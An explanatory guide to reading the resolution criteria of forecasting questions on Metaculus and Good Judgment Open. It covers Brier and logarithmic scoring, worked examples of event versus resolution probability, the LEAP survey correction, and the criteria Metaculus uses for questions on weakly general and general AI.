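# How to read the fine print of forecasting questions

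## What forecasters are scored on, and why misreading matters

Forecasting platforms are websites where people assign probabilities to future events and are scored once the outcomes are known. Two of the best known are Metaculus and Good Judgment Open. The physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin started Metaculus, which publishes questions on science, technology, AI and geopolitics. It combines its users' forecasts into a "community prediction", a median that gives more weight to recent forecasts. Good Judgment Open is the public site of Good Judgment Inc., which grew out of the Good Judgment Project. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers led that project, which won a forecasting tournament that the US intelligence community ran from 2011 to 2015. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (2019) reviews the project's findings about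 accuracy.

Every question on both sites comes with written rules, called the resolution criteria. Someone applies those rules to what happened and records an official outcome, called the resolution. Both sites score forecasts against the resolution, not directly against what happened.

The resolution usually agrees with the event in the question's title. When it doesn't, a forecaster can be right about the event and still lose points. The usual slogan for this is "forecast the resolution, not the event", which has no known author. It follows almost directly from how scoring works. People often add that a large share of bad forecasts come from misreading the question, but that is an empirical claim with little evidence behind it.

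### The parts of a question

Good Judgment Open's *What will be the closing value of shares of Tesla Inc (TSLA)* (2025) is a typical example. The title specifies the share price on 3 October 2025, and the possible answers are price bands. Everything else is in a single paragraph underneath, which starts with background on the stock. The shares had lost more than half their value since December 2024, amid worries about sales and about Elon Musk's work for the Trump administration. Under the rules that follow, forecasting stops on 2 October, and the price comes from Google Finance, the resolution source. If the stock splits before 4 October, Good Judgment adjusts the price to match.

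That last clause is part of the fine print, meaning the definitions, exceptions and fallback rules that most readers skim. A two-for-one split would halve the quoted price without making any shareholder poorer. A forecaster who expected a split but skipped the clause would assign probability to the wrong bands.

Metaculus divides a question into a background section, resolution criteria, sometimes a block of fine print, and three dates. Its *Question writing and submission guidelines* define the open date as when users can start forecasting, and the close date as the date after which they can no longer change a forecast. The resolution date is when the question's author expects the outcome to be definite. Metaculus describes this date as "often just a guess", and it isn't binding. The actual deadline is in the question's text, such as "before January 1, 2040", though people easily mistake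 the resolution date for it.

The resolver is the person or panel who records the outcome. On Metaculus, only administrators can resolve questions, except for a small number of high-impact ones whose criteria name an individual or group, called a Resolution Council, to decide.

On Metaculus, the resolution criteria, not the background, decide a question's outcome. In rare cases and on older questions, a resolver may need the background to make sense of the criteria, but the criteria still take precedence if the two conflict.

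The background to a forecasting question can mislead readers, as in a Good Judgment Open question about Tesla's market value. The background describes Musk's 2025 pay award, in which the first block of shares requires both a market value of $2 trillion and an operational milestone. The question's rules require only one closing value, as reported by CNBC, regardless of how the pay award calculates market value. A forecaster who mistook the award's conditions for the question's would wait for a milestone that doesn't affect the answer.

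### Why Metaculus compares the rules to a contract

Metaculus likens resolution criteria to a legal contract. By taking part, forecasters agree to have their accuracy judged by the method in the text. The site's main argument for sticking to the text is fairness. If two people read a question diligently and interpret it in different but reasonable ways, one of them will probably get a poor score through no fault of their own. The pooled forecast also suffers, because it averages answers to two different questions.

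Metaculus's standard is "a reasonable interpretation" of the text, which isn't always the literal one. Its example is a hypothetical question on whether a nuclear detonation will occur in a Japanese city by 2030. On a perfectly literal reading, the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki might already settle it, but Metaculus says common sense makes it a question about the next detonation. So a forecaster has to predict how a sensible administrator will read the words.

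### How the scores work

The Brier score is the squared gap between the forecast and the outcome, with Yes counted as 1 and No as 0. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the question resolves Yes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it resolves No. Someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 on each question, as the University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores* points out. The original 1950 version adds the squared gaps for both outcomes, so it runs from 0 to 2 and doubles all these figures. AI Impacts reports that the Good Judgment Project's tournament used that version. The examples below use the simpler one.

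Metaculus builds its scores on logarithms. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* gives the baseline score as

100 × (log₂ p + 1)

where p is the probability the forecaster gave to the outcome that the resolver recorded. Here higher is better, and a forecast of 50% earns zero. A forecast of 80% earns 100 × (log₂ 0.8 + 1) = +68 on a Yes. On a No, p is 0.2 and the score is −132.

Both are proper scoring rules, which means forecasters do best on average by stating what they actually believe. Metaculus gives the example of someone who thinks a question has an 80% chance of resolving Yes. On average, forecasting 80% scores +28, forecasting 90% scores +21, and forecasting 99% scores −34.

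These formulas score a forecast against the question's resolution. Take an invented question, "Will North Korea launch a long-range missile before 1 June?" A forecaster is 90% sure that the regime will try. But the missile might explode on the pad, which newspapers would probably report as a failed launch and plenty of people would count as a launch. Suppose the fine print requires the missile to leave the pad, and one attempt in three blows up before it does. The event probability, on the loose reading, is 90%, but the resolution probability, the chance that the resolver records Yes, is 60%.

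| Forecast | Average Brier score (lower is better) | Average baseline score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| 60%, following the fine print | 0.24 | +3 |
| 90%, following the title | 0.33 | −42 |

The forecaster in the second row knows as much about North Korea as the one in the first, but lost 45 points by skipping one sentence.

Under the Brier score, a misreading worsens the result on average by the square of the gap between the two probabilities, here 0.3² = 0.09, so small gaps matter little. The logarithmic score penalizes errors near 0% and 100% much more heavily. Suppose a forecaster says 99% on a question whose fine print lowers the true chance of a Yes to 90%. On average, the misreading adds only 0.008 to the Brier score but takes about 21 points off Metaculus's baseline score, which is logarithmic. On Metaculus, then, the fine print deserves the most attention when the answer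 looks obvious.

Two other features of Metaculus scoring make misreading a question matter more. Metaculus averages scores over the whole time a question is open, so if a forecaster discovers the crucial clause four-fifths of the way through, their earlier forecasts still determine most of their score. Its tournaments also rank people by a peer score, which compares each forecaster with everyone else on the question, so a forecaster can gain by avoiding a misreading that the others share. If everyone else had forecast 90% on the missile question, a careful reader who forecast 60% would expect a peer score of about +31.

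In practice, platforms' scoring rules have not always matched the theory. Sempere and Lawsen argued in *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms* (2021) that Good Judgment Open's scoring rule was not proper, and that Metaculus tournaments gave people an incentive to distort their probabilities to improve their chances of winning a prize. Metaculus changed its tournament scoring in March 2024 and calls the new method "essentially proper" when a tournament has enough independent questions. Reading the question correctly matters under all of these rules, because even a forecaster who games them is scored on how the question resolves.

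### What the platforms advise

Most of the published advice is for people who write questions. Metaculus tells them to define their terms, plan for edge cases and make sure the title doesn't give a mistaken impression of how the question might resolve. It also asks them to apply Tetlock's clairvoyance test, which a question passes if a clairvoyant could say definitely whether its criteria came true. "Will Country X be at war with Country Y?" fails, because countries now fight without declaring war. In the same guidelines, Metaculus recommends moving tedious details into the fine print to keep the question streamlined. That is sensible editing, but it puts the deciding clause where a hurried reader is least likely to look.

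Warren Hatch, Good Judgment's chief executive, told Thoman in *The Science and Skill of Superforecasting* that getting the question right is "half the work". Early in the intelligence tournament, when the government wrote the questions itself, one asked whether construction would begin on a canal through Nicaragua. Hatch thought a golden shovel in the ground would be enough. The shovel went into the ground but no further work followed, so it was unclear whether construction had begun. Hatch said that to prevent such disputes, the head of Good Judgment's question team, a trained attorney, now adds "almost like a little contract" setting out how the question will resolve in different circumstances.

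Ryan Adler, who leads that team, argues from the forecaster's side that if any element of a question is unclear, the result may be "a probability that means next to nothing" (*$1 Trillion into AI, and It Still Can't Ask the Right Questions*, 2025). In late 2025, he tried getting four AI chatbots to draft questions about the war in Ukraine. One draft set a 50% threshold for changes to sanctions without any way of measuring what half of the sanctions would be. An earlier Adler post, with a title beginning "What's a month?", drew the same lesson from a disagreement on CNBC about Tesla shares. Good Judgment published it in August 2025.

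Kathryn Cochran ran question development at Good Judgment. NonProphets' podcast interview *Kathryn Cochran on Designing Good Forecasting Questions* (2018) covers what forecasters can learn from how staff design and clarify questions, and the trade-off between rigor and relevance. Tighter rules make a question easier to resolve but may move it further from what people wanted to know. So even good authors never quite close the gap between event and resolution, because some of it comes from writing rules that give a clear answer.

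Good Judgment Open's question pages carry a standing line, "Confused? Check our FAQ or ask us for help", and Metaculus asks users to flag ambiguities as early as possible, because it holds complaints to a higher standard of evidence once a question has closed.

### How much error comes from misreading?

Examples of unclear or misread questions are easy to find. An entrant in the yearly prediction contest run by the blog Astral Codex Ten asked in a comment whether a nuclear "accident" had to be accidental, since their forecast would change if sabotage counted. In another year's contest thread, someone asked whether the judging criteria were visible anywhere or whether entrants had to guess from the headline question. The report on the LEAP survey of AI experts got one of the survey's own questions wrong. These cases show that misreading is possible and that definitions affect forecasts, but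 not how often misreading happens or how much harm it does.

Some of the favourite stories about misreading are about flawed questions. If the canal question never said what counted as construction, the fault was its author's, because even a careful reader couldn't have worked out the right answer. Gil's *Types of specification problems in forecasting* (2021) examines how a question's specification can limit what people learn from its forecasts. Counting such flaws doesn't measure how often readers are careless. Neither does the failure rate of Good Judgment's questions, which Hatch said had dropped to about 0% that year.

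The largest body of measurement comes from the Good Judgment Project. AI Impacts lists fifteen correlates of accuracy from it, including past performance, frequent updating, deliberation time, teamwork, intelligence, and a one-hour training module on probabilistic reasoning and bias whose effect lasted at least a year. Reading the question carefully is not on the list. Deliberation time may well include time spent on the fine print, but the figure doesn't separate that from time spent thinking about the subject of the question.

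The nearest thing to the slogan in that literature is Tetlock's warning against quietly swapping a hard question for an easier one. His example is a question on whether tests of Yasser Arafat's remains would find polonium. People replace it with the question of whether Israel would have been willing to kill Arafat, which confuses the event with the resolution. Tetlock uses the example as an illustration in a book and gives no error rate.

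When Tetlock's *Superforecasting* came out in 2015, the prevailing explanation for the best forecasters' edge was that they had overcome bias, according to Commoncog's *How the Superforecasters Do It*. A 2021 paper by Satopää, Salikhov, Tetlock and Mellers splits accuracy into bias, information and noise. Bias is a systematic lean towards Yes or No, information is how much of what forecasters know bears on the outcome, and noise is scatter in their forecasts that is unrelated to the outcome.

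Misreading a question is a separate problem from bias, noise and lack of information, but it could be mistaken for any of them. If everyone counts a failed launch as a launch, the forecasts will all tend to be too high, which looks like bias. If only half the forecasters do, their disagreement looks like noise. A forecaster who diligently tracks the wrong event will seem to lack information. Probabilities and outcomes alone aren't enough to distinguish these cases from ordinary bad judgment.

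Forecasters' own accounts differ. In *Some learnings I had from forecasting in 2020*, Linch (2020) attributed most of their own mistakes to emotional rather than technical causes. In the comments, two readers discussed Metaculus's question on artificial general intelligence, whose criteria differ considerably from the term's usual meaning. One thought it unclear what proportion of forecasters had read the fine print, and the other suspected, also without a count, that most Metaculus users were used to checking for such gaps.

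Getting one would not be hard. A platform could show forecasters a few borderline outcomes before they enter a probability, ask which would count as Yes, and compare their answers with the resolver's. It could also highlight the fine print for a random half of users and see whether they score better than the rest. Tolchard (2023), in *What to do when a question resolution doesn’t go your way*, recommends that forecasters go back over their reasoning after a surprise. This is good practice, but such post-mortems would be a weaker substitute because people explaining a bad score have a motive to blame the wording.

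A bad score is poor evidence of misreading. In the missile example, the misreader's average Brier score is 0.33, but 0.24 of that comes from uncertainty about the missile, which adds the same amount to the careful reader's score. The share of error that misreading could explain must also vary with the kind of question. For a question about a closing share price, the title and rules almost never differ in meaning, but they differ far more often when the title contains a word like "launch", "war" or "intelligence".

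## How to read a question before giving a probability

Tolchard's (2022) *A Guide to Making an Initial Forecast* takes newcomers to the RAND Forecasting Initiative through six steps, beginning with base rates (how often something has happened in similar cases) and ending with regular updates, but none of the steps involves the resolution criteria. Tolchard's example is whether a party will win a national election. The party has won 55% of all past elections and 30% of those in the last decade, so Tolchard suggests starting between the two. But a party can win the most votes without winning the most seats, or win the most seats without forming a government, and these three outcomes have their own base rates. A forecaster needs to know which one the question counts as winning to choose the right base rate.

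The platforms' rules, and the questions that have gone wrong, suggest seven things to do first.

### 1. Restate the question from the criteria alone

It helps to ignore the title at first, read the criteria, and write one sentence saying what has to happen for a Yes. The forecaster can then compare that sentence with the title. Someone who forecasts the title will lose points wherever the two differ.

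*Write Resolution Criteria That Hold Up*, a guide from FutureSearch, which sells AI forecasts, gives an example of a question title that is useless by itself. "Will Waymo expand to London?" could refer to a press release, a testing permit or a paying passenger, and these come months apart.

The restatement is only a check on understanding. The forecast should be based on the original wording, because summaries lose exceptions. One of FutureSearch's sample questions requires the US president to sign a bill giving NHTSA, the road safety regulator, explicit authority over automated driving. Executive orders, agency rules and state laws don't count. Anyone who shortened this to "Will the US regulate self-driving cars?" would include the chance of all three in their forecast. FutureSearch says paraphrased fine print is the most common cause of a forecast disagreeing with a market "for the wrong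 reason", but gives no figures.

### 2. Define each term and each join

Ordinary words in a question are often ambiguous. In 2016 Michael Dickens and Buck Shlegeris bet on whether, by the end of 2021, a restaurant would regularly sell an item made mainly from a cultured animal product for under $100. Gil describes how hard the bet was to settle. A company called SuperMeat had a test kitchen that served cultured meat, at first for free, and it was unclear whether the kitchen was a restaurant or was selling anything. It was also unclear whether "regularly" had to hold at the end of 2021 or whether any earlier period would do. The two needed an arbiter, who gave a ruling but wasn't certain it was correct.

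Words like "regularly" and "reliably" need numbers for how often and for how long. If the criteria don't give them, the forecaster has to spread probability over the numbers a resolver might choose. Even "higher" can need a definition. In a question comparing two estimates of the monthly change in US private payrolls, Good Judgment Open (2025) specified that +20,000 is higher than −40,000, in case anyone ignored the signs.

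A question can also combine issues that could be decided differently. When President Trump's tariffs reached the Supreme Court, the prediction market Polymarket offered one contract on whether the Court would rule in their favour. The case covered two sets of tariffs, "reciprocal" and "trafficking", which rested on different executive orders and different facts. In *One Question, Two Tariffs*, Adler explains that he wrote two questions for Good Judgment because the Court could have upheld one set and struck down the other. Good Judgment's forecasters at first thought the reciprocal tariffs were more likely to be struck down, and their two forecasts converged only after the oral arguments in November. The Court ruled against both sets in February 2026, and Adler considers it luck that Polymarket never had to decide what a split ruling would mean.

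Suppose a forecaster gives the Court an 80% chance of striking down the reciprocal tariffs and a 70% chance of striking down the trafficking ones. The chance that it strikes down both is then between 50% and 70%, and the chance that it strikes down at least one is between 80% and 100%. Reading an "and" as an "or" would therefore raise the forecast by 10 to 50 percentage points, even though the forecaster's view of the law hasn't changed.

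### 3. Fix the window

The start date is the easiest part to forget. One Metaculus question was whether Facebook would introduce a feature explaining its news feed recommendations before 2026. Facebook had done so before the question opened, which the question's writer didn't know, and Metaculus resolved it as ambiguous.

A deadline of "by 2018" could mean before the year begins or before it ends. "Before 1 January 2018" is clearer but still doesn't specify a time zone. Metaculus uses Coordinated Universal Time (UTC) unless the text names another zone, so that deadline passes at 7 p.m. on 31 December in New York. Good Judgment Open closed its year-end Tesla questions at 08:01 UTC, which is a minute past midnight in California. A company announcement made late on New Year's Eve in the United States could therefore count on Good Judgment Open but come too late on Metaculus.

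The forecaster also needs to know which events have to happen inside the question's time window. For Good Judgment Open's *How many total vehicles will Tesla deliver in 2025?* (2025), the deliveries had to happen in 2025, but the figure came from a fourth-quarter press release that Tesla would publish after the question had closed. For Good Judgment Open's *Before 1 January 2026, will Tesla announce that Elon Musk has ceased* (2025), whose full title continues "or will cease to be the company's sole CEO", only the announcement had to come before 1 January, and the change itself could follow months later.

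On Metaculus questions about when something will happen, the answer is the date the criteria were met, even if the proof arrives later. If the answer is a whole month or day and the text doesn't say which point in it to use, Metaculus takes the midpoint. For example, it uses 15 January for a January unemployment figure and noon UTC for a single day.

Time periods need the same care as deadlines. Adler asked "What's a month?" in Good Judgment's newsletter after the word caused a disagreement about Tesla shares on CNBC. Hardly anyone would stop to define it, but for a share price, "a month" might be the calendar month so far, the last 30 days, or the last 21 or so trading days. If a share closes at $300 on 7 July, $320 on 31 July and $310 on 7 August, it is up over the past month but down for August so far. Two people could disagree about whether it rose and both be right.

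A forecaster's probability has to reflect the question's deadline. Tetlock's *Superforecasting* describes an experiment in which some people estimated the chance that Syria's Assad regime would fall within three months, and others the chance that it would fall within six. Ordinary forecasters averaged 40% for three months and 41% for six. Superforecasters, the most accurate participants in Tetlock's forecasting project, said 15% and 24%. If the risk is 15% in each three-month period, the chance over six months is 1 − 0.85² = 28%, so the superforecasters were close to consistent. By the same calculation, 40% over three months implies 64% over six, not the 41% that ordinary forecasters gave.

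### 4. Check the source

Some questions depend on data that nobody will publish. Adler had chatbots draft questions about the war in Ukraine and found that Google's Gemini wrote questions as if exact casualty counts and troop positions to the nearest kilometre would be available. A forecaster answering such a question is mostly predicting what the resolver will do without the data.

The source named in a question's rules may not confirm an event even if it happens. Gil describes a contract on the betting exchange TradeSports about whether North Korea would launch a missile that left its airspace. North Korea launched one, but the rules required confirmation from the US Department of Defense. The department declined to comment, treating the details as an intelligence matter, so the contract resolved No. The probability of a Yes therefore depended on whether the department would confirm a launch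 as well as on whether one happened. A TradeSports spokesman said traders had a duty to know a contract's rules before betting on it.

Revisions are easier to overlook. The payroll question on Good Judgment Open resolves on the August figures as first reported, so later corrections don't matter, and a forecaster with a good model of the true number of jobs would need to predict the first estimate instead. By contrast, Metaculus resolves some questions on early results, such as those on election night, and resolves them again if the final count disagrees.

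If a source shuts down or becomes inadequate, Metaculus administrators try to find a functional equivalent. A question's text can override this, for instance by saying that the question tracks one organization's publications regardless of anyone else's. So "according to the CDC" may name a stand-in for the true number of COVID deaths, which administrators could replace, or it may make the CDC's own number the thing to forecast. Metaculus admits that many questions don't make clear which meaning applies. A change in the source's method is harder to handle, because few question writers include a rule for it, and it can lead Metaculus to annul the question.

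### 5. Find out who decides

The same wording can lead to different outcomes depending on who resolves the question. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, discusses a market on whether Iran's leader, Ali Khamenei, would be "out of power", which included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties". It is unclear whether that would cover getting stuck in a lift for half an hour and missing an important meeting. On the exchange Kalshi, a staff member with good judgment decides. On Polymarket, holders of a cryptocurrency called UMA vote, and those on the losing side forfeit some of it. A Polymarket trader therefore has to predict what voters will expect other voters to say, while a Kalshi trader can consider what a sensible person would say.

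This matters less when the resolver is predictable. Gil thinks that if the spirit of a question is clear and the arbiter is trustworthy, people can just forecast the spirit. The best evidence of whether that applies is the resolver's clarifications on the question, staff comments under it, and rulings on earlier questions with the same wording. Forecasters also have reason to check back for new clarifications, because a forecast stands until its owner changes it, even if an administrator has since settled the point it depended on.

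### 6. List the ways to a technical Yes or No

Before giving a probability, a forecaster can look for ways the question could resolve Yes without the event in its title, or No even if that event happens. *Best practices for question writing*, an online guide, adapts an example from a real Good Judgment Project question about whether an incident in the South China Sea would kill anyone by 2018. Several countries have rival claims to that sea, and the question's author presumably had a military confrontation in mind, but a warship accidentally running over a fishing boat would have met the criteria. Another of the guide's examples asks whether any government will have nationalized an AI lab by 2024. The answer could be Yes if the US government took over Ford to keep it making cars, because Ford had a research division working on self-driving.

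Sometimes the question writer deliberately includes a technical route to Yes. Under the fine print of the Good Judgment Open question on Musk, a leave of absence or the appointment of a co-CEO would count, so the question would resolve Yes even if Musk stayed in charge of Tesla and shared his title with a colleague.

Participants can also create a technical outcome themselves. Gil quotes a trader describing a Polymarket contract on how many times the rapper Soulja Boy would tweet in a week. Under the rules, the count was his total tweets at the end of the week minus his total at the start, so deleting old tweets lowered it. Someone went on his live stream, tipped him a couple of hundred dollars and offered more if he deleted some tweets. He did, and at least one person made $30,000.

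The same guide for authors warns about questions whose answer depends on something dull. One example is how soon an AI system will beat people at the game Angry Birds. Few researchers were entering the yearly competition, and results had been getting worse, so the date depended mainly on whether anyone competent would try, even though the question sounds like one about progress in AI.

### 7. Raise doubts early

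Metaculus applies a stricter standard to late complaints about problems that nobody mentioned while the question was open. A short comment about a problem on the first day therefore keeps a later complaint about it from facing that standard, even if no one replies.

Early comments are also more likely to get a useful reply. A clarification that changes a question's meaning hurts everyone who read it differently, so administrators prefer to issue one while the question is new and few scores would be affected. They are more cautious later, unless the criteria contradict each other or the clarification adds detail without changing the meaning.

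In a tournament that ranks people against each other, a forecaster who has spotted a loophole gains by keeping quiet about it. By contrast, Gil reported in 2021 that Polymarket was offering bounties of hundreds of dollars to people who found flaws in its criteria.

### From the event to the resolution

The first six steps give a forecaster the numbers for a short formula. Let E be the event in the title, in its ordinary sense. Then

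P(Yes) = P(E) · P(Yes | E) + P(not E) · P(Yes | not E)

P(E) is the event probability and P(Yes) is the resolution probability. P(Yes | E) is the chance of a recorded Yes if the event happens, and technical Nos bring it below 1. P(Yes | not E) is the chance of a recorded Yes if the event doesn't happen, and technical Yeses raise it above 0. Someone who forecasts from the title assumes that P(Yes | E) is exactly 1 and P(Yes | not E) is exactly 0.

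Suppose a forecaster in the South China Sea case gave a deadly clash a 5% chance, and thought that without one there was a 60% chance of a fatal accident that would count. The probability of a Yes is then 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.62. These numbers are invented, but counting accidents does raise the forecast. When an event is unlikely, most of the probability of a Yes can come from cases where the question resolves Yes without it. If an event has a 2% chance, a 3% chance of a technical Yes without it more than doubles the correct forecast, to about 5%.

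The formula assumes that the question will end in a Yes or a No. A real chance of annulment needs separate treatment.

### The LEAP question

A survey of AI experts shows how easily people confuse these probabilities. The Forecasting Research Institute runs LEAP, a panel that forecasts AI progress. One survey question described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios up to 2030. The institute's report originally said that the average expert saw a 23% chance that the world would most closely match the rapid scenario, but the survey hadn't asked for that probability.

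A critic of the report used a simplified version of the item to show why the difference matters. Imagine that the question is whether the panel will pick "rapid" in 2030 as the best description of what happened. An expert believes that there is a 23% chance of rapid progress. If it comes, the expert thinks the panel will say "rapid" 90% of the time, and if it doesn't, 20% of the time. So

P(Yes) = 0.23 × 0.9 + 0.77 × 0.2 = 0.207 + 0.154 = 0.361

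and the right forecast is 36%. An expert who answered 23% would be giving an honest view of AI and a poor forecast of the panel. On average it would cost (0.361 − 0.23)² ≈ 0.017 in Brier score, or about 6 points of Metaculus's baseline score. Nor does this depend on the panel leaning towards "rapid". With a 10% chance of error in either direction, the forecast should still be 28%.

The real item instead asked what percentage of the panelists would choose "rapid", which is a share of people rather than a probability. Suppose the expert expects 90% of them to choose it if progress is rapid and 20% if it isn't. LEAP scored this item by squared error, so the best answer is the average of the possible shares, weighted by their probabilities, which is again 36%. If it had used absolute error, the best answer would have been the median, 20%.

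The calculation also works in reverse. Under the same assumptions, an expert who understood the item and answered 23% would give rapid progress only about a 4% chance, since 0.2 + 0.7 × 0.04 ≈ 0.23. The 90% and 20% are made up, so 4% is not an estimate of the experts' real view, but the example shows that the published sentence could have been very inaccurate.

Nobody knows how many respondents answered the item as written. It was three and a half pages long, nearly all of it describing the scenarios, with no reminder of the question at the end. One respondent, a superforecaster, admitted misreading it. The institute had already dropped another item, about students' use of AI, because so many people had misinterpreted it.

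After the criticism, the institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of LEAP panelists to choose the rapid scenario. But it defended asking about the panel's votes, because they can be counted. A direct question might be impossible to score, since people may still disagree in 2030 about which scenario came true. Ezra Karger of the institute also argued that asking about the panel is useful when an individual is stubborn, because someone who will say "rapid" whatever happens can still give a fair forecast of what their peers will say.

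The point about scoring is a good one. Karger's second argument is weaker, because readers can't separate a person's view of AI from their view of the panel using one number. A forecast of 50% might come from someone who is undecided about AI and trusts the panel completely, or from someone who thinks the panel will answer at random. The critic suggested asking both questions, the direct one first and the scoreable one second, which would also have made them harder to confuse. Karger said the mistake had no large effect on the report's five main findings, each of which rested on several pieces of evidence. The critic accepted that one item out of 18 didn't discredit the rest.

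### When a quick check will do

Going through all seven steps for every question would waste time. For a closing share price or an official statistic, you usually only need to read the criteria once and note the deadline, the source and any exceptions. That takes a couple of minutes and would catch a stock split or a rule about first-reported data.

The full procedure is worth following when the title contains a word that people argue about, the criteria have several parts, or the deadline is years away and the source may not last that long. It is also worth following for forecasts near 0% or 100%, where Metaculus's logarithmic score penalizes a misreading most heavily.

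AI can help sort questions. Alexander (2026) reports in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional forecasting questions, and that general models such as ChatGPT and Claude are only about six months behind the specialized ones. FutureSearch recommends reading the reasoning behind an AI forecast. If most of it is about what the question means rather than what will happen, the criteria are too loose. A forecaster can paste each question's full text into one of these models, check the reasoning for that sign, and read closely only the questions that show it.

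How precise a question needs to be also depends on its answer options. FutureSearch gives "When will Anthropic IPO?" as an example of a question so clear that it needs no criteria. But a company usually sets its share price the day before trading starts, and it files the paperwork well before that. Whether "IPO" means pricing or trading will almost never matter if the possible answers are years, but it determines the answer if they are days.

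## AI questions: AGI definitions and benchmark thresholds

Questions about AGI, or artificial general intelligence, need the closest reading because people don't agree on what AGI means. After OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that AGI had arrived. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Neither gave a definition or a test, as AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out, and no test of AGI is generally accepted.

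A forecasting site can't score a question about AGI without an operationalization, a measurable stand-in for the vague idea. Metaculus has two well-known ones, for "weakly general AI" and "general AI".

### The four tests for "weakly general AI"

Anthony (2020), in *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised*, asked Metaculus users for a date. The criteria, which Our World in Data's *Date Weakly General AI is Publicly Known* (2020) reproduces, require a single system that can do four things:

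- reliably pass the kind of Turing test that could earn a chatbot silver in the Loebner Prize
- score at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd Schema Challenge, such as Winogrande
- reach the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, the US college entrance exam, using only images of the pages
- learn the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge from the screen and explore all 24 rooms, with the equivalent of less than 100 hours of play

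In February 2026, Wharton professor Ethan Mollick posted that AI had met all but one of these criteria. He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the Winograd test and GPT-4 with the SAT, which left only the game, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). Blockchain.News' *Weak AGI Criteria Debate* (2026) reports that he repeated the point in March and added that forecasters now expected weak AGI later than they had before ChatGPT.

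Mollick's list names three different models, but the question requires a single system. That system must also be integrated enough to, for example, explain its reasoning on an SAT problem or report its progress during the game. A newer model can presumably do whatever GPT-3 could, but someone still has to demonstrate this or vouch for it.

**The Turing test.** In a Turing test, a judge questions a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. The Loebner Prize was a Turing test contest for chatbots. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)*, a 2023 forum post, describes the 2018 final, which had four judges and four rounds. In each round, a judge questioned one bot and one person by text for 25 minutes. A bot had to fool half the judges to win silver.

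Metaculus's administrators read the criterion as an adversarial test with reasonably well-informed judges, because earlier Loebner judges had asked the bots Winograd questions. The best-known trial of GPT-4.5 used five-minute chats with ordinary participants. The trial is good evidence that the model can pass for a person in casual conversation, but it does not meet the administrators' standard. A judge with 25 minutes can find a weakness and keep testing it.

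Chatbots can also fail for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. The creator of Mitsuku, the bot that won bronze in 2018, noted that giving the exact population of Norway makes a bot look less human. Refusing on principle to discuss chemical weapons would also reveal that it is a bot. A company could probably train both habits out of a model, but it would have to want the model to pass for a person.

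The word "reliably" is also a problem. If a bot imitated a person perfectly, each judge would be guessing and would have a 50% chance of being wrong. The chance that at least two of the four judges guess wrong is 1 − (1 + 4)/16 = 11/16, or 69%, so the bot would still miss silver about three times in ten.

At least the question doesn't depend on the Loebner Prize itself, which ended after 2019. Metaculus' 2021 question *When will the Loebner Prize award a silver medal for an AI* did depend on it, and resolved as ambiguous in March 2025.

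**The Winograd test.** Winograd questions ask what a pronoun refers to when only common sense can settle it. Mollick seems to have credited the wrong model. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-3 scored about 78% on Winogrande, well short of 90%. Later models have done much better, and critics of the forecast mostly argue about the other tests.

The 75th percentile on the SAT is a rank among students, equivalent to a score of 600 in 2016. Blockchain.News misreported this as "approximately 75% SAT accuracy", which would mean the share of questions answered correctly.

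A clause about training data matters much more. In Our World in Data's 2023 copy of the question, the system must have had fewer than ten SAT exams in its training data. Other quotations of the same sentence end after the mention of images of the exam pages and leave out this limit. The difference suggests that someone edited the rule, though it is unclear when or why.

With the limit in place, almost any current model's eligibility is doubtful, because AI companies train on enormous amounts of text and rarely publish a full list of it. In the comments on the prediction market *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, one trader bet that every current model had seen SAT questions, and that nobody would exclude them from a training run to satisfy Metaculus. Without the limit, this is one of the easier tests. A forecaster who relies on someone else's quotation of the criteria could therefore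 misjudge the date by years, and should check the live page.

**Montezuma's Revenge.** A specialized program that mastered the game wouldn't count, because the same system has to pass the other tests. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* provides some indirect evidence that a general model could do it. GPT-6 Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels in a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. But those games are turn-based, whereas Montezuma's Revenge requires well-timed jumps. It is also unclear what "learn" means for a model already trained on walkthroughs of the game, or whether recorded play in its training data would count towards the 100 hours.

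The question can resolve without a public demonstration if the developers make a "confident credible statement" that an existing system meets the criteria. Brockman's remark wouldn't qualify, because it was about AGI and didn't mention the tests. If people disagree about whether a system meets the criteria, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses decide by majority vote.

The recorded date is the day someone first publicly described the system and its capabilities, even if the judgement that it passed comes much later. It can therefore make sense to put some probability on past dates.

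### The stricter question and the current medians

Metaculus's "general AI" question requires a single�system to pass a two-hour adversarial Turing test, assemble a model car from instructions, and pass tests of general knowledge and programming.

The general question has harder tests than the weak one, but its resolution rules are looser in one respect. Its author and two experts could resolve it by vote, without a demonstration or a statement from the developers. The weak question calls for a vote only when people dispute whether a system qualifies.

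Metaculus showed these medians in the second half of 2026, with the middle half of the community's probability in brackets:

| Question | Median in October 2025 | Median in the second half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI | 17 October 2027 | 3 September 2027 (23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029) |
| General AI | June 2033 | 8 November 2030 (26 March 2028 to October 2036) |

### Are forecasters answering the criteria?

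People often cite these dates as forecasts of AGI. In one online exchange, a commenter called both underlying questions bad because their criteria don't match what most people mean by AGI, and nobody knows whether forecasters are applying the criteria or their own idea of AGI. Another person replied that users of a site like Metaculus should be reading the criteria, and that if they were, the medians, then 2027 and 2032, were unreasonably early because of the Turing test and the SAT limit.

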